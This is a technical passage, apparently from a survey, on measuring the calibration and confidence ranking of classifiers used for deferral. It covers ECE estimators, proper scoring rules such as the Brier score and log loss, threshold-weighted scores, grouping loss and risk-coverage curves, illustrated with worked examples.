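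The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total amount the gap rises and falls as the score goes from 0 to 1. If the gap rises from 0 to 0.10 and falls back to 0, $V$ is 0.2, and with 2,000 cases the shortfall is at most 0.0006. Random noise is the larger problem, since for a calibrated model with scores near 0.8, the standard deviation of the estimate on 2,000 cases is about 0.0036, which corresponds to a gap of 0.06.

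Chatterjee and Barber tested the estimator on simulated data and on the four review classifiers for which binned estimates had performed poorly. Without tuning, it came closer to their reference value than the binned estimates did. The main restriction is that cases must have an order, so the estimator works with a single score but not with a vector of class probabilities. A single score is usually enough for deferral, because the evaluator can treat each top answer as right or wrong.

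### Smoothing and the distance from calibration

A kernel estimator replaces the bin with a weighted average in which nearby scores count more. It has no boundaries, but the evaluator has to choose a bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A bad choice can produce a large bias. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one kernel estimator had the least bias of all methods on perfectly calibrated models and by far the most on realistic ones. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) instead adds random noise to the model's raw outputs, which makes the resulting calibration error possible to estimate, but choosing the amount of noise is much like choosing a bandwidth.

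Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE sets the smoothing bandwidth automatically. It plots each case's error (the outcome minus the score) against the score and smooths the errors with a bell curve, so that nearby errors of opposite sign cancel. The estimated calibration error is the area between the smoothed curve and zero. The software adjusts the bandwidth until the bandwidth equals this estimate.

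This prevents the jump seen when Model A's right answers moved from 0.800 to 0.801. The true calibration error went from 0 to 0.319, but SmoothECE would go from 0 to about 0.011. The difference arises because SmoothECE tracks another quantity, the distance from calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, define it as the average change in the scores that would turn them into a perfectly calibrated set:

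$$\mathrm{dCE}(f)=\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\ \mathbb{E}\,|f(X)-g(X)|$$

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that moving every score by at most 0.001 changes this distance by at most 0.001. The true calibration error is never smaller than the distance and can be much larger.

The distance itself is hard to obtain. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is always fast, and that the number of cases needed to estimate it grows with the number of possible inputs. Most evaluators have only scores and outcomes, and Błasiok and colleagues proved that a measure computed from these alone can at best place the distance roughly between a number and its square. For example, if their interval calibration error is 0.10, the distance could be anywhere from about 0.01 to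 0.10.

For evaluators who want to keep using bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the binned ECE. The sum is an upper bound on the distance. With ten bins, however, the added width is 0.10, which is more than the calibration error of many models.

SmoothECE also has practical limits. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) had to reduce the test data to 5,000 cases because of memory limits. It also found that SmoothECE's diagram made it harder to choose between histogram binning and isotonic regression, because the diagram doesn't show how well the scores separate the cases. This omission matters for deferral too. SmoothECE is close to 0 for both versions of Model A, but a threshold can isolate the errors only in the updated version.

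### Measuring how much recalibration would help

V-ECE starts from a different description of calibration error: it is the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove. Model B shows why this works. If the loss is the squared difference between the score and the outcome, Model B's average loss is

$$0.8\times 0.01^2+0.2\times 0.91^2=0.166$$

The best recalibration of Model B replaces 0.99 with 1 and 0.91 with 0, which lowers its loss from 0.166 to 0. This drop of 0.166 is Model B's squared calibration error, the square of the 0.407 calculated with twenty bins. Recalibration can't lower Model A's loss, so its squared calibration error is 0 even though its loss is not.

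Nobody knows the best recalibration in advance, so the evaluator has to learn one from the test data:

1. Split the test cases at random into five groups.
2. Fit a recalibration method to the scores and outcomes in four groups.
3. Apply it to the fifth group and measure how far the loss falls.
4. Repeat for each group, average the five drops, and report 0 if the average is negative.

Unlike ECE, this method tests its recalibration on held-out cases. ECE's binning amounts to fitting a recalibration curve and measuring its distance from the scores on the same cases, so noise in the curve counts as miscalibration. On held-out cases, a noisy curve makes predictions worse, so recalibration reduces the loss by less. No fitted method can beat the best one on average, so the estimate is, in expectation, a lower bound on the true calibration error. A single estimate can still be too high by chance,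 and replacing negative averages with 0 raises the expected value slightly.

ECE estimates the average gap, which no ordinary loss gives. *V-ECE* uses a loss that depends on the original score. For a single confidence score, each case contributes its outcome minus its original score if recalibration raises the score, and the original score minus the outcome if recalibration lowers it. Recalibration raises the scores of Model B's right answers, which contribute 0.01 each, and lowers the scores of its wrong answers, which contribute 0.91 each. The average is 0.190, which is the true calibration error.

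The recalibration method therefore only has to get the direction right. A crude method that lowered all of Model B's scores to 0.80 would move the scores of correct answers in the wrong direction, but the estimate would still be 0.174. Squared error is harder to estimate accurately, because any gap between the recalibrated score and the true accuracy lowers the estimate.

By default, V-ECE recalibrates with temperature scaling, then uses small decision trees to correct the remaining miscalibration. On a laptop, this took about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases with two classes and 2.6 seconds with more than two. The method also handles the whole probability vector, since the trees can take all the class probabilities as input.

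### How V-ECE performed in its benchmark

*V-ECE* compared estimators on data for which the true calibration error was known. It started with real classifiers from 43 datasets, 176 with two classes and 168 with 3 to 26 classes. For each classifier, a separate model, TabICL, learned from at least 8,000 cases how the probability of each class depends on the classifier's scores. The experimenters treated these learned probabilities as the true ones, so they could calculate the true calibration error exactly. They then drew new labels from these probabilities three times for each test set and gave the estimators only the scores and the new labels.

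With two classes, most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the average gap on 69 to 98% of the draws. The V-ECE variants overestimated it on 13 to 34% of the draws according to the main text, and on 6 to 27% according to the appendix tables. The V-ECE estimate was typically 84% of the true average gap with two classes and about 70% with more. The only competing method for more than two classes, a kernel estimator, typically gave more than twice the true value.

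Squared calibration error was much harder to estimate. V-ECE's typical estimate was 37% of the true value with two classes and 30% with more, according to the paper's text, or 48% and 34% according to the appendix tables. An evaluator who takes such an estimate at face value will think the model is better calibrated than it is. With two classes, V-ECE beats the debiased estimator on squared error according to the text, but the tables show a statistical tie and a typical debiased estimate at 97% of the true value. The debiased estimator also runs thousands of times faster, so V-ECE has no clear advantage for this task.

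Estimates that are too high for every model can still rank the models correctly. With two classes, SmoothECE ranked the eight models on each dataset by average gap more accurately than V-ECE did, with a rank correlation about 0.1 higher. With more classes, V-ECE ranked them best.

The benchmark included only classifiers for tabular data, so the results may not apply to image classifiers or language models. The true map is also a model's estimate, and noise in that estimate could make the map more irregular than real miscalibration and harder for every method to recover. Many of the two-class models were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the results are most informative about small errors, where all the estimators are least accurate.

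### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, but they have opposite effects on deferral. Suppose a system acts on answers scored 0.90 or more and sends the rest to a person. One model scores a group of cases at 0.95 when 85% of its answers are right, and another scores its group at 0.85 when 95% are right. Both have a calibration error of 0.10. The system acts on all of the first model's cases, and 15% of them become silent failures. It sends all of the second model's cases to a person, although 95% of the answers were already right.

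*V-ECE* splits the error into these two parts exactly. If $c$ is the confidence in the chosen answer and $a$ the true accuracy at that confidence,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|c-a|=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c-a,0)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(a-c,0)\big]$$

The first term on the right is overconfidence and the second is underconfidence. To estimate them, the evaluator separately adds up the cases whose scores the recalibration lowers and those whose scores it raises. For Model B, overconfidence is $0.2\times0.91=0.182$ and underconfidence is $0.8\times0.01=0.008$. In simulations with known answers, the method attributed the error to the correct direction, and it split the error evenly when half was overconfidence and half was underconfidence.

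Mean confidence minus accuracy gives only the difference between the two parts, which is 0.174 for Model B. It would be 0 for a model with 0.10 of each, even though that model both lets errors through and defers too much. The split is also an average over all scores, so if the system already has a threshold, the evaluator should recompute the split on the accepted cases alone. Overconfidence at a score of 0.6 does no harm if the system defers those cases.

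The same construction can ignore gaps below a chosen tolerance or give some classes more weight. For instance, a hospital could count only gaps above 0.02.

### Intervals and tests

A calibration error measured on one test set needs an estimate of how much of it is due to chance. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original with replacement and recomputes the measure on each. It works badly for ECE because resampling adds noise to a sample that is already noisy. For the calibrated model on 200 scans with ten bins, the expected ECE is 0.071, but the bootstrap values would average about 0.10. An interval built from them would almost never include the true value of 0. Sun and colleagues published a confidence interval designed for the squared error in 2024, which Chatterjee and Barber cite.

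Lane describes consistency resampling, which draws new scores from the data but generates the outcomes from an assumed calibration curve. If the evaluator assumes perfect calibration, so that a case with a score of 0.8 is right with probability 0.8, the results show the range of ECE values a perfectly calibrated model would produce. For the 200 scans, about 5% of these values would be above 0.10, so a measured ECE of 0.15 would be evidence of miscalibration.

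The ranking estimator leads to a test without resampling. Under perfect calibration and with many cases, the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\;\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}}}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2(1-z_i)^2}}$$

roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level. In simulations, this test detected miscalibration about as often as the strongest kernel test and ran orders of magnitude faster. Chatterjee and Barber also give a version with a guaranteed false-alarm rate at any sample size, though it detects less.

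A simpler check compares mean confidence with accuracy. It misses errors that cancel but needs far fewer cases to detect a general tendency. For scores near 0.8, the smallest significant results are approximately these:

| Test cases | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Root mean square gap in the ranking test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.055 | 0.136 |
| 2,000 | 0.018 | 0.077 |
| 20,000 | 0.006 | 0.043 |

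With 200 scans, the hospital can detect that a classifier is 6 points too confident overall, but not a subtler pattern of errors. Lane notes that with a large enough sample, a test will reject any real model, because none is perfectly calibrated, so the evaluator should look at the size of the error as well as the p-value.

### Whether a forecaster can game the measure

Noise also creates an incentive to hide information. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probabilities for 200 cases, all slightly different and close to 0.8. If it reports those probabilities, ten equal-count bins give an expected ECE of 0.071. If it reports 0.80 every time, all the cases fall into one bin and the expected ECE drops to 0.023. A developer who selects models by ECE on small test sets will therefore tend to pick ones with less informative scores.

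Theorists call a calibration measure truthful if honest reporting gives the best expected result. The ranking estimator has this property if the forecaster scores every case by the same fixed rule and the cases are independent random draws. Chatterjee and Barber proved that its expected value over such draws is never negative, and that it is 0 for a calibrated model. A forecaster therefore can't improve its expected result by withholding information, but it can do equally well that way, because a constant score equal to the overall accuracy is also calibrated. The evaluator needs a proper scoring rule to reward the more informative forecast.

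### Which estimator to use

If a system either acts on its top answer or defers, the evaluator can label each top answer right or wrong and use the two-class methods, however many classes there are. The evaluator needs to assess the whole probability vector only if a decision depends on the other probabilities. The cutoffs below are rough because the right choice also depends on how the scores are distributed.

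| Situation | What to compute |
|---|---|
| Top answer, fewer than about 500 cases | Mean confidence minus accuracy, with an interval, and a test of calibration |
| Top answer, about 500 to 10,000 cases | Debiased estimate with equal-count bins, and V-ECE split into over- and underconfidence |
| Top answer, more than about 10,000 cases | The same, or the ranking estimator, repeated for each important subgroup |
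| Whole probability vector, about 1,000 cases or more | V-ECE for the average gap, read as a lower bound |

In the small-sample case, a calibration error estimate would mostly reflect noise, so it is better to say that there are too few cases to tell. With a few thousand cases, it helps to report both equal-count ECE, which is usually too high, and V-ECE, which is usually too low. If they are 0.05 and 0.03, the true average gap is probably around those values, though the pair is not a confidence interval. V-ECE can use beta calibration, a three-parameter curve, instead of decision trees here. In the two-class benchmark, this version estimated the average gap slightly more accurately and took a few milliseconds.

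The smallest test set used to estimate calibration error for the whole probability vector had 915 cases, and the largest number of classes in the benchmark was 26. None of the estimators here has been shown to work for a classifier with 1,000 classes, so the evaluator would do better to measure calibration error separately for each of the few classes that affect the decision.

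## Scoring probabilities with the Brier score and log loss

A forecaster judged only on calibration has no reason to report anything more specific than the overall accuracy. A scoring rule assigns each case a loss based on the reported probability and the outcome, and the evaluator averages these losses over the test set. Under a suitable rule, a forecaster who knows more and reports it honestly can expect a lower loss.

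### Proper and strictly proper rules

Let $p$ be the reported probability of an event, and let $y$ equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is $q$, a rule $\ell$ has the expected loss

$$\ell(p,q)=q\,\ell(p,1)+(1-q)\,\ell(p,0)$$

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule as proper if $\ell(q,q)\le\ell(p,q)$ for all $p$ and $q$, where $\ell(p,q)$ is the expected loss from reporting $p$ when the true distribution is $q$. No report then has a lower expected loss than the truth. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. A rule that assigns the same loss in every case is proper but useless, so evaluators want a strictly proper rule.

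The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$. Its expected value for one case is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is 0 at $p=q$ and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The second term remains even for a perfect forecast. Reporting a probability 0.1 too high or too low raises the expected loss by 0.01.

For a forecast $p$ of an event with true probability $q$, log loss is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is negative below $q$ and positive above it. The expected loss therefore has its only minimum at $p=q$, so log loss is also strictly proper.

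Absolute error, $|p-y|$, is not proper. If the true probability that $y=1$ is $q$, its expected value is $q+p(1-2q)$. For $q=0.8$, this falls steadily from 0.80 at $p=0$ to 0.20 at $p=1$. An honest report of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.32, so the forecaster does better by reporting 1.

To score a whole probability vector, many papers add up the squared errors over all classes. With two classes, this sum is twice the Brier score above. Other papers divide the sum by the number of classes, so two published Brier scores may be on different scales.

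### Calibration and refinement

For deferral, the event to score is "the prediction is right", and $p$ is the confidence score $s$. Take all the cases with the same score $s$, and let $a$ be their accuracy. By the formula above, with $a$ in place of $q$, their average squared loss is $(s-a)^2+a(1-a)$. Averaging over all scores gives

$$\text{Brier score}=\mathbb{E}\big[(s-a)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[a(1-a)\big]$$

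The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is the refinement, which is 0 if the predictions at each score are either all right or all wrong. Log loss also splits into a calibration term, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence $a\ln\frac{a}{s}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-s}$, and a refinement term, the average entropy $-a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a)$.

Here is the split for Model A, whose scores are all 0.80, and Model B, whose scores are 0.99 on right answers and 0.91 on wrong ones.

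| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.166 |
| – calibration error | 0 | 0.166 |
| – refinement | 0.160 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| – calibration error | 0 | 0.490 |
| – refinement | 0.500 | 0 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the models have opposite faults. The two rules also rank the models differently, although both are strictly proper. Propriety guarantees only that the true probability has the lowest expected loss, so two proper rules can rank other forecasts differently.

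Unlike ECE, an average loss has no upward bias in small samples, and its standard error is easy to compute. On 1,000 cases, Model A's Brier score is lower than Model B's by 0.006, with a standard error of about 0.003. Log loss is lower for Model B by 0.011, but the standard error is about 0.013, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

The split is harder to estimate than the total loss because nobody knows the accuracy at each exact score. Berta and colleagues showed that the refinement equals the lowest loss any recalibration could achieve, a fact V-ECE also uses to estimate calibration error. They therefore suggest estimating the refinement as the loss that remains after temperature scaling. When they tracked both parts during the training of an image classifier, calibration error and refinement reached their minima at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimized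 neither. They recommend stopping at the lowest refinement and then recalibrating.

Proper scoring rules can rank two models differently even when both are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart (2026) proved in *Proper Calibeating* that if the squared calibration error goes to 0, so does the calibration error under every proper rule with bounded losses. But refinement can still rank the models differently under different rules. Suppose two calibrated models are each right on 80% of cases. The first assigns a confidence of 1.00 to half its cases and 0.60 to the other half. The second assigns 0.95 to 70% of its cases and 0.45 to the rest. The second has the lower Brier score (0.108 against 0.120), but the first has the lower log loss (0.337 against 0.345).

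An evaluator who scores the event "the prediction is right" should also report accuracy. A language model that answered every question wrongly and stated a confidence of 0 each time would have a perfect Brier score of 0, because the score would measure only how well the model assessed its own answers.

### A proper score combines losses at every threshold

Suppose a system acts when its confidence is at least $t$ and defers otherwise. Charge it $t$ for acting on a wrong answer and $1-t$ for deferring a right one. With these charges, acting and deferring have the same expected loss at a confidence of exactly $t$. For a threshold of 0.95, an accepted error costs 0.95 and a needless deferral 0.05, so the error counts 19 times as much. As a formula, the loss is

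$$L_t(s,y)=(1-y)\,t\,\mathbf{1}\{s\ge t\}+y\,(1-t)\,\mathbf{1}\{s<t\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, write a proper score as a weighted combination of these losses:

$$\ell(s,y)=\int_0^1 w(t)\,L_t(s,y)\,dt$$

The Brier score has the constant weight $w(t)=2$, and log loss has $w(t)=1/(t(1-t))$. Integrating the loss with weight 2 over all thresholds $t$ gives the Brier score. A wrong answer with score $s$ incurs a loss at every threshold up to $s$, for a total of $\int_0^s 2t\,dt=s^2$. A right answer incurs a loss at every threshold above $s$, for a total of $\int_s^1 2(1-t)\,dt=(1-s)^2$.

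The weight also explains why absolute error is not proper. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, consider losses that depend only on the distance between probability and outcome. For such a loss $\phi$ with slope $\phi'$, wrong answers require the weight $\phi'(t)/t$ and right answers require $\phi'(1-t)/(1-t)$. The loss is proper exactly when these weights are equal. For squared error both are 2, but for absolute error they are $1/t$ and $1/(1-t)$.

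The disagreement over Models A and B also comes from the weights. Both models act on every case below a threshold of 0.80 and defer every case above 0.99, so their losses differ only between those thresholds. From 0.80 to 0.91, Model A defers every case while Model B still acts on its 200 errors. From 0.91 to 0.99, Model B acts on exactly the cases it gets right, and Model A defers them.

| Thresholds | Better model | Advantage in Brier score | Advantage in log loss |
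|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.91 | A | 0.012 | 0.057 |
| 0.91 to 0.99 | B | 0.006 | 0.067 |

The Brier score weights both ranges equally, so Model A's larger advantage in the lower range gives it the better score. Log loss weights a threshold of 0.95 about twice as heavily as one of 0.87, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

### Weighting the score towards the thresholds in use

If a system will act only on probabilities above 0.95, most of an ordinary proper score comes from decision thresholds that the system will never use. Thresholds above 0.95 contribute about 1% of Model A's Brier score (0.002 of 0.160) and about 8% of its log loss (0.041 of 0.500). Two models could therefore have almost the same Brier score but differ greatly in how safely they act above 0.95.

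When the threshold is fixed, the evaluator can simply average $L_t$ at that threshold. At 0.95, Model A's loss is 0.04, because it defers 800 right answers, and Model B's is 0. When only a range from $a$ to $b$ is known, the evaluator can average over that range. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, found a shortcut that avoids computing an integral. Raise every score below $a$ to $a$ and lower every score above $b$ to $b$, then do the same to the outcomes. If $\bar s$ and $\bar y$ are the results, the average loss is

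$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar s)^2-(y-\bar y)^2\big]$$

The printed formula omits the 2, which does not affect rankings. Between 0.95 and 1, Model A's average loss is 0.0200 and Model B's is 0.0008, so the near-tie becomes a clear win for Model B.

The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper. It treats probabilities of 0.30 and 0.94 alike because the system would defer both cases. If those probabilities matter for another purpose, the evaluator can add a small multiple of the ordinary Brier score to make the total strictly proper. The restricted score can also depend on very few errors. If one of Model B's right answers at 0.99 had been wrong, its average loss would have roughly doubled.

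Flores and colleagues tested the approach on the decision to offer women tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer. Published guidance puts the risk that justifies the drug anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. One of the four models they compared had been trained with a 2% threshold. It had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, and the worst log loss. When both measures were restricted to thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the same model did best on each, with a Brier score of 0.00055 against 0.00066. The ranking stayed the same under moderate changes to the range.

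The threshold view assumes that every deferral carries the same penalty, so it doesn't account for a radiologist who is much better at reading some kinds of scan than others.

### Confident errors and wrong labels

The loss for a single wrong answer shows the main practical difference between the two rules.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Squared loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
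| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

In a test set of 1,000 cases, one wrong answer with a confidence of 0.999999 adds 0.014 to the average log loss, which is more than the difference between Models A and B. A language model that states "100%" for even one wrong answer has an infinite log loss. Software usually avoids this by replacing 1 with a number slightly below it, but the result depends on which number is used. A limit of $1-10^{-7}$ gives the wrong answer a loss of 16, and a limit of $1-10^{-15}$ gives it a loss of 35.

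Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily, which is useful when such errors are dangerous. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.999 to answers that are correct only 99% of the time, so that errors are ten times as common as predicted. Its log loss is 0.070, a quarter higher than the 0.056 it would have if it assigned 0.99. Its Brier score is only slightly higher, at 0.0100 instead of 0.0099.

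A faulty answer key can produce the same numbers. If the model is always right but 1% of the labels are wrong, its log loss at a stated 0.999 is again 0.070, and would fall to 0.056 at a stated 0.99. Neither log loss nor the Brier score can distinguish real errors from labelling errors, although labelling errors affect the Brier score less. An evaluator who uses log loss should therefore inspect the cases with the largest losses by hand, since each is either a serious failure or a labelling mistake, and a few dozen of them often make up much of the total.

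### Rare events

The Brier score responds weakly to rare events, because a small probability can be wrong by a large factor and still be close in absolute terms. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.100, while a forecast of 25% has 0.1125. If the event is an error by the system, the forecast that rules out any error gets the better score. Log loss reverses the order, since the forecast of 0% has an infinite expected loss.

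Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, show that the Brier score can favor the wrong test. In their scenario, 20% of patients have a condition that is fatal if missed but easy to treat. One test detects the condition in 95% of the patients who have it and correctly rules it out in 50% of those who do not. For the other test, these rates are 50% and 95%. Doctors would want the first test, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.41 against 0.14. Even assuming that every patient is healthy gives a better score than the first test, 0.20, because most of the patients in the average are healthy.

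Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit, the share of patients correctly treated minus the share treated needlessly, with needless treatments weighted by $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the treatment threshold. At a threshold of 5%, net benefit is 0.169 for the first test and 0.098 for the second. Flores and colleagues reply that the problem is the range of thresholds, not proper scoring. When they reran the comparison with the Brier score restricted to relevant thresholds, its rankings closely followed those of net benefit at 5%.

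Another remedy is to report the squared loss separately for each outcome. Prati and Johari proved that, among measures built from the class frequencies and these separate losses, only those that ignore the frequencies are unaffected when one class becomes rarer. For deferral, the two classes are right and wrong answers. Model A's average loss is 0.04 on right answers and 0.64 on wrong ones; Model B's is 0.0001 and 0.83. The loss on wrong answers shows Model B's overconfidence directly, however few errors it makes. But a developer should not optimise either loss alone, because a model could reduce its loss on wrong answers to 0 by giving every answer a confidence of 0.

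### Common misreadings of the Brier score

Hoessly lists five mistakes in how researchers read the Brier score. The first is to treat 0 as the score of a perfect model. If outcomes are uncertain, even a forecaster who knows every true probability has a positive score. When the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that forecaster's expected score is 0.167. A score of exactly 0 more likely means an error in the data or the software.

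The second mistake is to compare scores from different test sets. If every case is a fair coin toss, the perfect forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. On the evenly spread cases, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by up to 0.1 scores about 0.17. The worse forecaster gets the lower score because its cases are easier. Using test sets with the same overall event frequency does not fix this, since the frequency is 50% in both sets here.

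A miscalibrated model can have a lower Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one, although some researchers also take a low score as evidence of calibration. Model A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.160, while a model with 0.90 confidence in every answer and 99% accuracy scores 0.018.

The last two mistakes concern the baseline. If the overall accuracy is $\bar a$, a constant forecast of $\bar a$ scores $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, which is 0.160 for an accuracy of 80%. A model that scores near this value may be uninformative, like Model A, but if every case really has an 80% chance of being right, 0.160 is the best score any forecaster can expect. A score above the baseline can result from chance in a small test set or from miscalibration, as with Model B's 0.166, so it does not prove that a model is useless.

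### Grouping loss

Refinement itself has two parts. Some of it is uncertainty that no model could remove using the available inputs. The rest arises because the model gives the same score to cases that it could have told apart. *Beyond calibration* (2022) and other work call this second part the grouping loss, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) notes that the split also holds when the evaluator scores only the top answer. For the Brier score, let $r$ be the true chance that the prediction is right given everything in the input. Then

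$$\text{Brier score}=\mathbb{E}\big[(s-a)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(a-r)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[r(1-r)\big]$$

The expected Brier score is the sum of calibration error, grouping loss and irreducible loss. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) illustrates these terms with an event that has a probability of 0.9 in half of cases and 0.1 in the other half. A model that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so its calibration error is zero. Its Brier score of 0.25 consists of a grouping loss of 0.16 and an irreducible loss of 0.09.

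The earlier hospital classifier, which was right for 90% of adults and 70% of children at a score of 0.8, has a milder form of the same fault, with a grouping loss of 0.01. A system that acts at 0.8 accepts errors three times as often for children as for adults. No check based only on scores and outcomes can reveal this, because all these cases have the same score. Recalibration cannot help either, because it gives the same new score to every case that had the same old one.

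An evaluator needs the inputs to detect grouping loss. One way to detect it is to divide cases with similar scores by age, hospital or another feature, and compare the groups' accuracies. The variation between groups, minus sampling noise, is a lower bound on the grouping loss, because each group may still mix cases with different risks. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest estimating each case's true probability with a stronger reference model, though the result then depends on how good that model is. To reduce the loss, the developer has to change the score itself so that it uses more of the input.

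### Scoring a model that hides its probabilities

Companies that offer language models through an interface often do not reveal the probabilities. Plaud and colleagues showed that an evaluator can still estimate a proper score with one yes-or-no query per case. The method follows directly from the threshold formula:

1. Draw a random threshold $T$ between 0 and 1 for each case.
2. Ask whether the hidden score is at least $T$.
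3. Compute $L_T$ from the reply and the known outcome, and multiply it by the weight $w(T)$. If some thresholds are more likely than others, also divide by the probability density of $T$.
4. Average the results over all cases.

Suppose a right answer has a hidden score of 0.8, so its true squared loss is $(1-0.8)^2=0.04$. At a threshold of 0.9 the reply is no, and the estimated loss is $2\times(1-0.9)=0.2$. At 0.5 the reply is yes, and the estimate is 0. The average estimate over all thresholds is 0.04, so the method is unbiased.

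For a yes-or-no question, some interfaces let the evaluator make this query with logit bias, a setting that adds a constant to the model's raw output for a chosen word. Lowering the output for "true" by 2.2, the log-odds of 0.9, makes the model answer "true" only if it originally gave "true" a probability of at least 0.9. The evaluator can also show the model a proposed answer and ask whether it is correct, as with P(True), to get a score for the event "the prediction is right".

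Drawing thresholds at random adds variance to the score. For the Brier score, it adds at most 1/3 per case. For Model A, it raises the variance per case from 0.058 to 0.120, so the evaluator needs about twice as many cases for the same precision. For log loss, the added variance grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1. At a confidence of 0.99, a wrong answer adds about 78. Plaud and colleagues recommend drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1, which kept the variance much more stable in their simulations.

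They also adapted the method to temperature scaling and tested it on four open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With one query per calibration example, it recovered over 98% of the improvement in log loss achieved with full access to the probabilities. Matching that result by reconstructing the hidden probabilities took five or six queries per example. The experiments only simulated a restricted interface, and the method for proper scores works only for events with two outcomes.

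## Drawing the risk-coverage curve and reducing it to one number

A proper scoring rule uses the numerical value of every confidence score, but a system that only accepts or rejects cases uses only the order of the scores, because changing the threshold moves a cut-off along the ranking. The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the cases above each possible cut-off.

### Drawing the curve

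1. Sort the test cases from the highest confidence to the lowest.
2. Accept the first case, then the first two, and so on until the system has accepted all $N$.
3. At each step, compute the selective risk, the share of accepted cases that are wrong.
4. Plot it against coverage, which is $k/N$ after $k$ cases.

If $e_i$ is 1 when the prediction with the $i$-th highest confidence is wrong and 0 when it is right, the selective risk after $k$ cases is

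$$R_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i$$

Models A and B had almost the same Brier score, but their curves look nothing alike.

| Coverage | Selective risk, Model A | Selective risk, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Model A gives every case the same score, so deferring some of them doesn't lower its error rate, and its curve is flat at 20%. Model B's curve stays at 0 until the system has accepted all 800 right answers, then rises as it accepts the 200 wrong ones. Both curves end at 20%, the error rate without deferral. Any recalibration that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the curve unchanged, so the curve doesn't show Model B's overconfidence.

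Sorting by confidence does not determine the order of tied cases. If the software keeps them in file order and the file lists the right answers first, Model A's curve will be identical to Model B's. If the file lists the errors first, the curve starts at 100% risk and the area under it is 0.52 instead of 0.20. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates confidence scores for image classifiers, therefore gives tied cases the risk they would have on average in random order, by counting each case as its group's average error. That average is 0.2 for all of Model A's cases. The formula in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) assumes that no two scores are equal, so it needs this correction for a model that states its confidence in round percentages. The system can reach a point inside a tied group only by choosing among the tied cases at random.

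### The area under the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks at all $N$ steps:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k$$

The area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.200 for Model A and 0.0215 for Model B, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret this area as the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random.

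AURC depends on the error rate as well as on the ranking. For an error rate $e$, a random order has an AURC of $e$, and a perfect ranking has

$$\mathrm{AURC}^*=e+(1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

A model that is wrong on 60% of cases has an AURC of 0.234 even if it ranks them perfectly. That is worse than the 0.200 Model A gets with no ranking at all. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which tests confidence scores for identifying molecules from mass spectra, therefore reports the area relative to the area for a random order.

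Excess AURC subtracts the area of the perfect ranking, $\mathrm{AURC}-\mathrm{AURC}^*$. Its inventors meant it to measure ranking quality alone, but accuracy still affects it. For scores unrelated to correctness, excess AURC is 0.179 at an error rate of 20% and only 0.020 at an error rate of 2%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. Normalized AURC goes one step further and divides the excess by its value for a random order:

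$$\frac{\mathrm{AURC}-\mathrm{AURC}^*}{e-\mathrm{AURC}^*}$$

This gives 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one at any error rate.

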